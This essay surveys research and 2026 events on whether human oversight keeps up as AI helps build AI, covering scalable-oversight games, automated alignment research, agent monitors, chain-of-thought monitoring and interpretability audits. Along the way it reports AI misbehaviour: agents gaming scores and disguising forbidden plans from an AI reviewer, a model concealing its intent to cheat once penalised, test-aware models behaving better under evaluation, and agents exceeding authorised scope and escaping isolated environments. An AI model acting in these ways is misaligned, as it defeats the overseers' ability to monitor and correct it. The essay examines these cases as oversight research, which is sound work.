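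Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a whole research system, including the people in it. Whether one improvement sets off further improvements that compound depends on

R = χa/h

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system through review, testing and deployment, and h is how quickly further progress becomes harder. (Burtsev writes σ for h.) Gains compound from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

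Suppose a is 6 and h is 2. If half of the potential gain gets through, R is 1.5. If stricter review lets only a quarter through, R falls to 0.75, so progress continues but no longer compounds. However, a company that gives its reviewers better tools may approve good changes faster and more often, which raises χ, so better oversight can speed up the process it has to keep pace with.

The speed of improvement also depends on the length of the development cycle. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a small improvement grows at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ, where τ is the time the improvement takes to feed back into research. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect takes at least about ten months to double, however much computing power the company adds. If the delay is a year, that minimum doubles.

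Burtsev also simulated how long AI would take to get from general human-level ability to superintelligence, using illustrative thresholds. It took 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. In the second case, overseers would have less than one development cycle to adapt. They might also get little warning, because R can pass 1 before progress looks unusually fast. Burtsev stresses that no measurements exist for the main parameters, so the simulations are not forecasts.

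One careful company may not be enough to keep R below 1. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Each would be stable alone, but together they have an R of 1.2.

Delays also strongly affect progress in Luuk's (2026) simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The simulated agents search for useful ideas among many useless ones. A more intelligent agent picks the best idea more often, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time can therefore progress at most nine times as fast as one that picks it 10 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

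In a digital setting, the more intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as the less intelligent one. When some steps also needed slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because it wasted little time on bad ideas and so spent a larger share of its time waiting for permission. Slow physical experiments increased the total time even more, from 9.4 units in the digital setting to 902 for an agent that always chose the best idea.

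These limits hold only if intelligence cannot make a test quicker. They are also weaker in digital work, as Luuk acknowledges, and most AI research is digital. Authorisation steps can still help overseers by reducing the new uncertainty they face each month, which gives them time, but they have to use that time to learn about the system.

### Can weaker judges supervise stronger systems?

In scalable oversight, weaker judges, human or AI, supervise stronger systems. Experiments on it come closer to measuring whether oversight can keep pace, because they compare how much the judges and the systems each gain from greater ability.

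Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against each other in four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to evade it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right about a factual question.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program.
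- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for its play as Guard and as Houdini. If these ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers then plotted these ratings against Chatbot Arena scores, a measure of general ability based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

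The slope of each line shows how much a role benefits from general ability. Suppose Guards gain 1 point for each point of general ability and Houdinis gain 2. If both sides start level and gain 100 points of general ability per generation, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 36 per cent after one generation and 24 per cent after two. If the slopes are swapped, the Guard's chance rises to 64 and then 76 per cent.

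In the experiments, Guards gained more than Houdinis from greater capability in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, while Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code. More capable models won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at concealing the working ones. So in some tasks oversight can fall behind as models improve, but this does not happen in every task.

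Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, both slopes are 1, and the final system is 400 general points stronger than the first Guard. A single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step is more likely to succeed, but the whole chain succeeds only 52 per cent of the time. Without the initial advantage, the chance of success is 9 per cent with one step and 6 per cent with two.

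With the measured slopes and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of overseeing a system 400 points stronger was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate figure is hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. These results are a strong warning against relying on overseers much weaker than the system they oversee. They do not show that control falls with each improvement, because overseers may improve too and keep the gap small. The games were also simple, the models misbehaved only because their prompts told them to, and the calculation treats the steps as independent.

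*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of debate with people, involving 507 participants across five experiments. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy did not improve.

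Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Judges also did somewhat better on related questions that the debate had not covered, but this could easily have been due to chance. Debate therefore helped people, though more than four in ten individual judges still chose the wrong answer.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When neither was instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall may have been due to chance. These judges were weak only compared with the debaters, as they were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it.

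Part of the explanation may be how judges use criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments on code and logic problems in which one AI proposes an answer and another criticises it. The criticism helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

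AI advisers that cooperate sometimes help human or AI judges more than advisers that debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. Overseers may therefore have to change their methods as the gap between them and the system changes.

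Another approach, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, trains the stronger system directly on a weaker one's judgements. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that this work investigates whether a strong model can outperform the weak model whose labels it learned from. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would get with correct labels is recovered. If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model would score 90 per cent with correct labels, a strong model that scores 80 per cent with the weak model's labels has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

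That calculation requires the correct answers, so researchers can do it only for problems that someone can already solve. In more recent work, AI agents search for better training methods.

### AI researchers that work on alignment

If AI agents can do alignment research, W might grow with AI capability instead of with the number of human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures:

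- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in data
- power-seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that the source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
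- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would study earlier research, propose a training method and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five public safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers withheld a further test from the agents.

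The highest-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents could do so repeatedly.

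The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so it overstates how good their method is. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

In a second study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on a behavioural test of the ten failures to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. A weaker AI therefore helped to align a stronger one, but the difference in ability was small and the early version had already received some alignment training.

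The variety of the agents' ideas stayed about the same or fell slightly while their results improved. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals were variations of one approach. A research process, like a model, can therefore get better without becoming more varied. But if the usual approach has a flaw that no test detects, all the proposals may share it.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that resembled the tests or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would not recognise it. None of the 39 became a reported result. The real rate may be higher, because the agents and the AI that confirmed suspected cases were both Claude Opus 4.8, and the second could have missed the same things as the first.

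### Is evaluation harder to automate than capability?

All ten failures already had tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the most important alignment problems lack such tests. A team can run a model's code to see whether it works, but it cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to betray its users to see whether it would. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence means.

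Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make mistakes in these judgements even without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. The systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, or produce arguments too difficult for people to follow. Human research contains errors too, but in most fields later experiments expose them. In alignment research, an error might not become clear until a dangerous model is already in use.

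They also worry about how to combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the only possible error is a false assumption that all ten share, the chance is 20 per cent. Copies of one AI may well share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Debate and similar methods break a large question into smaller ones, but they do not yet have a good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are linked.

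Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. The experiments with automated researchers don't refute their argument, because the failures studied were deliberately chosen to be easy to score. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days. In 48 hours, an agent could complete at most 96 training runs of 30 minutes, but only one two-day experiment.

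The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of alignment people can turn into reliable tests. AI help could make W grow quickly if people can build such tests for most of the dangerous failures. But if the worst ones are hard to test for, AI could produce a lot of alignment research and still leave overseers with little evidence about whether the next system is safe.

### Who oversees the helpers?

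An overseer who relies on AI help also needs to know how reliable that help is. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An AI screener catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It passes the 288 flagged actions to a person, who can find 90 harmful ones by reading less than 3 per cent of the total.

Ten harmful actions remain among the 9,712 that the screener passed. If the person also checks 500 of those at random, the sample is more likely than not to contain none of the ten, so even a careful spot check may suggest that the screener misses nothing. People can test the screener with less effort by planting harmful examples, but this measures only how well it catches the kinds of harm they have thought of.

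A second screener could reduce the misses from ten to one if it also caught 90 per cent and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If both were copies of the same model with the same blind spots, all ten would still get through. Different models may help, though models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes.

Checking the helpers doesn't have to lead to an endless series of overseers, because people can sometimes verify a helper's claim directly, even when they could not have discovered it themselves. For example, a helper that reports a fault in a program can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the overseer can run the program on that input. It is much harder to verify a report that a program has no faults, or that a model has no dangerous intentions.

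Human judgement may therefore limit how fast W can grow. Suppose checking an improvement takes ten hours of staff time, and AI can take over nine of them. Even if AI did its part instantly, the same staff could do at most ten times as many checks as before. In the invented example, alignment work could then remove at most 800 units a month, and improvement growing at 10 per cent a month would add more than that after about 22 months.

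The limit would also apply to improvement if nobody could use a new version until a person had finished that last hour of checking. New versions would wait in a queue while the system in use stayed the same. The company would give up some speed and would have to keep to the rule even when its competitors did not.

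## Has human oversight weakened as AI has begun to help build AI?

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's *When AI builds itself* calls human code review a new bottleneck. This doesn't show that oversight as a whole has weakened, because people also rely on automatic monitoring, outside evaluation and the power to stop a training run, and these have not all changed in the same direction.

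### How far self-improvement has gone

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It has also become much better at research with a fixed goal. As a standard test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

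Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

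In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

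The index counts a task in full once it moves from just below AL4 to just above it, so a small improvement across many similar tasks can look like a sudden change. Claude also produced the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, one set of Claude models investigated how staff carried them out, and another Claude model assigned the levels.

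None of this shows how much faster AI development has become. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the point of "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company defines this as progress that is, or that it expects to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

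METR's November study estimated that progress had roughly doubled, which casts serious doubt on the company's August position. Its main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

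METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI #193*, thezvi reported that Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic already meets that definition.

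Cotra also estimated what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, she reckons that methods must improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model, where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally,

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because each discovery also uses up some of the easier ideas, Cotra estimates that the current figure is perhaps 10, but is very uncertain. Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. If Cotra is roughly right, each researcher now has several times as many results to understand in the same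 working day.

Others doubt the doubling itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports two objections, that Anthropic removed too much of the evidence for anyone to check the result and that its spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the second objection, because companies also spend computing power on experiments and on running agents. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds METR's own caveats that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress.

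Other companies report similar developments, with less outside scrutiny. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in November 2026 it rated a model "High" for self-improvement for the first time, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to therandomarchivist's *2027*.

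The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that, as of the end of November, people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The evidence so far therefore concerns self-improvement that people take part in or supervise, and does not directly show what would happen without them.

### Can people keep up with the work?

Human oversight is most clearly under strain in code review. Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed change. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer improves on human review alone.

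The automated reviewer may not catch enough bugs to make up for the increase in code. If 30 such bugs a year used to get past human reviewers, 240 would get past them with eight times as much code and the same number of bugs per line. The automated reviewer would catch a third of those, leaving 160. To get back to 30, Claude's code would need over four-fifths fewer of these bugs per line than the old code had. But many Anthropic staff think the quality of Claude's code is now roughly equal to that of human code.

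Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because staff check it less carefully. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, the technology policy professor Thomas Cao warns that engineers who cannot check agents' work in time can become "rubber stamps". He suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it might be. This would distinguish between the two explanations, at least for problems that somebody eventually finds.

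Automatic monitoring covers far more than people could. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The company analysed more than a billion of the monitor's decisions. Reading a billion decisions at one minute each would take more than 100,000 full-time staff a month. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or at least 21,000 that month.

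A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. If each took 20 minutes to read, one person could read those 50 in about 17 hours. Anthropic could afford to have people read more of them, but reading all 100,000 would take more than 800 full-time staff.

These figures measure how much activity the monitors check, so they don't show how many dangerous actions get through. A monitor that blocks one action in 47,000 may be catching nearly every dangerous action or only the obvious ones. Attacks by outsiders are a better test of the system. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 project in which METR tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring.

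People now read a smaller share of the work, and machines check more of it. Whether this weakens oversight overall depends on how reliable the machines are and whether people look closely at the cases that matter.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Modern language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer can read the reasoning as well as the actions. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant properties of a model's behaviour from its visible reasoning and actions. Researchers measure it by giving some runs a hidden property and testing whether the observer can identify those runs.

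METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on software tasks and some also pursued a side task. A monitor model reviewed the agents' actions and tried to identify those with a side task. Its accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. METR also measured how much it helped the monitor to read the agent's reasoning.

A good score has to reward both catching the hidden task and leaving innocent runs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), multiply the two rates. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the guilty runs and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores

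0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it never clears anything, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale they examined did not make them much harder to monitor. But at the same reasoning effort, larger models tended to be harder to monitor than smaller ones.

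Developers can damage this form of oversight by using it carelessly. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model while penalising it whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With strong enough penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. A company that wants to keep this evidence therefore has to avoid penalising the model for its reasoning, even when that reasoning looks bad. Monitorability depends on the size of the model, the length of its reasoning and how its developers train it, so it has no natural tendency to rise or fall with each improvement.

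### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing by studying its internal calculations. Progress in this field improves oversight without relying on the model's honesty.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested its value in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, though they also used ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. The result supports access in general more than any one technique, and it comes from teams who knew to look for a problem.

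Anthropic has also used these methods on a model it was about to release. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes internal patterns linked to the model recognising that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, which the researchers could discover only by changing its internal state.

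In both examples, researchers were looking for a particular property. Neither method can yet fully describe what a large model will do, and failing to find a hidden objective doesn't prove there is none.

### Can anyone still measure the systems?

Evaluation has become harder because models now score near the top of existing tests. METR described Claude Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research from its code and data, they went from about 20 per cent to nearly full marks in fifteen months. When every new model scores close to 100 per cent on a test, the test no longer shows how much they differ.

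New models also arrive faster. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, probably finishing two of them during the study. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each faster round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next one. If testing takes 8 weeks, halving the interval between models from 24 weeks to 12 cuts the time left to correct what the tests reveal from 16 weeks to 4.

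Outside scrutiny, by contrast, has grown. METR's list of partnerships with AI companies includes a review of a pilot Anthropic report in October 2025, then two projects in March 2026, two in May and one in August. The two November studies followed. In its May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and it neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

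For the November study, Anthropic gave METR far more information, including scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and about 15 staff interviews. In exchange, Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the removals in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

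This worry is sensible, but it means the reason to keep evidence about self-improvement secret grows stronger as the evidence gets better. A few outside experts now know much more than they did a year ago, while everyone else has to trust their judgement.

### Was the acceleration predictable?

People who cannot predict a model's individual actions may still be able to forecast how capable the next model will be and prepare for it. If such forecasts remained accurate as AI took over more of the research, overseers would at least know roughly what capabilities to expect.

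They held up only partly. The unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, though thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The *AI 2027* team has since brought forward the predictions in its widely read forecast, and its members now expect AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

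A change of pace makes forecasts wrong, but not necessarily for long. Someone who expects a score to rise by 10 points a year will be surprised when it rises by 19. If the new pace continues, the next forecast may be as accurate as earlier ones. If the pace keeps rising, forecasters will keep underestimating it, and by more if companies keep their best models private. One year of data is not enough to tell which is happening.

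### Failures, pauses and restarts

In mid-2026, agents being tested at leading AI companies took unauthorised actions against outside organisations. The most serious known case involved OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face.

Cybernews reports that OpenAI quarantined the model weights and delayed the relevant training runs. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run in late August. In September, another agent reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened safeguards. The company also limited access to the strongest cyber abilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November, OpenAI had published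 a safety report on a later model, the one it rated "High" for self-improvement.

Containment failed because the agents did things that their developers had meant to prevent. But people then found out, stopped the training and changed the safeguards, so they could still observe, judge, correct and stop the agents. In the case of the shelved release, people intervened earlier, when the company found the problem in its own tests and kept the model from the public.

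The second incident makes the recovery look less complete. Either the first repairs left another way out, or the newer agents were better at finding one. A company that fixes faults only after agents expose them is relying on every fault being survivable, as these were.

Pausing also depends on the company's willingness to fall behind competitors. Anthropic writes that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. It would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. METR's estimate of doubled progress covers the period up to October and shows no sign that the call had slowed Anthropic by then.

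Some oversight may come from outside the companies. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own staff's, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. California has sued OpenAI and proposed a power to order shutdowns. If these plans take effect, the companies that lose money by stopping would no longer be the only ones deciding whether to stop.

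### Why the record cannot isolate self-improvement

Showing that control falls with every improvement would take a long series of comparable measurements, and very few have been published. Anthropic's automation index has two widely reported points, February and August. The monitoring figures cover a single month, and the figures for safety work's share of computing power cover a single week in July. That week, safety work used 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, or 12 per cent where AI drove the work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's warning that this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

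Most of the numbers also come from companies that have a stake in the results. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that its study appeared shortly before Anthropic's share listing, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but might also bring stricter regulation, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

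Even incident counts can mislead. Suppose a company had 2 serious incidents when it ran 3,000 agents, and 10 when it ran 30,000. The count rose fivefold, but the rate per agent halved. Better monitoring can also raise the count. If a company goes from detecting 20 per cent of incidents to detecting 80 per cent, it will record four times as many even if nothing else has changed.

There is also no agreed measure of control to compare with capability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that subtracting one from the other would require fixed definitions in common units, so their capability-control gap remains a way of organising questions. A company could measure something narrower, such as the share of planted faults its reviewers catch in a fixed set of tasks, and repeat the measurement with each new model.

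Even if oversight has weakened, the cause would still be uncertain. During 2025 and 2026, AI took over more of the research, but companies also trained larger models, ran more agents, gave them more access and competed harder for customers. Any of these other changes could have strained oversight without self-improvement. To isolate the effect of self-improvement, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability and access that differed in how much AI had helped to build them. They would also have to give each model's overseers the same time and tools, since a model that arrives sooner may be harder to control only because people have had less time to study it.
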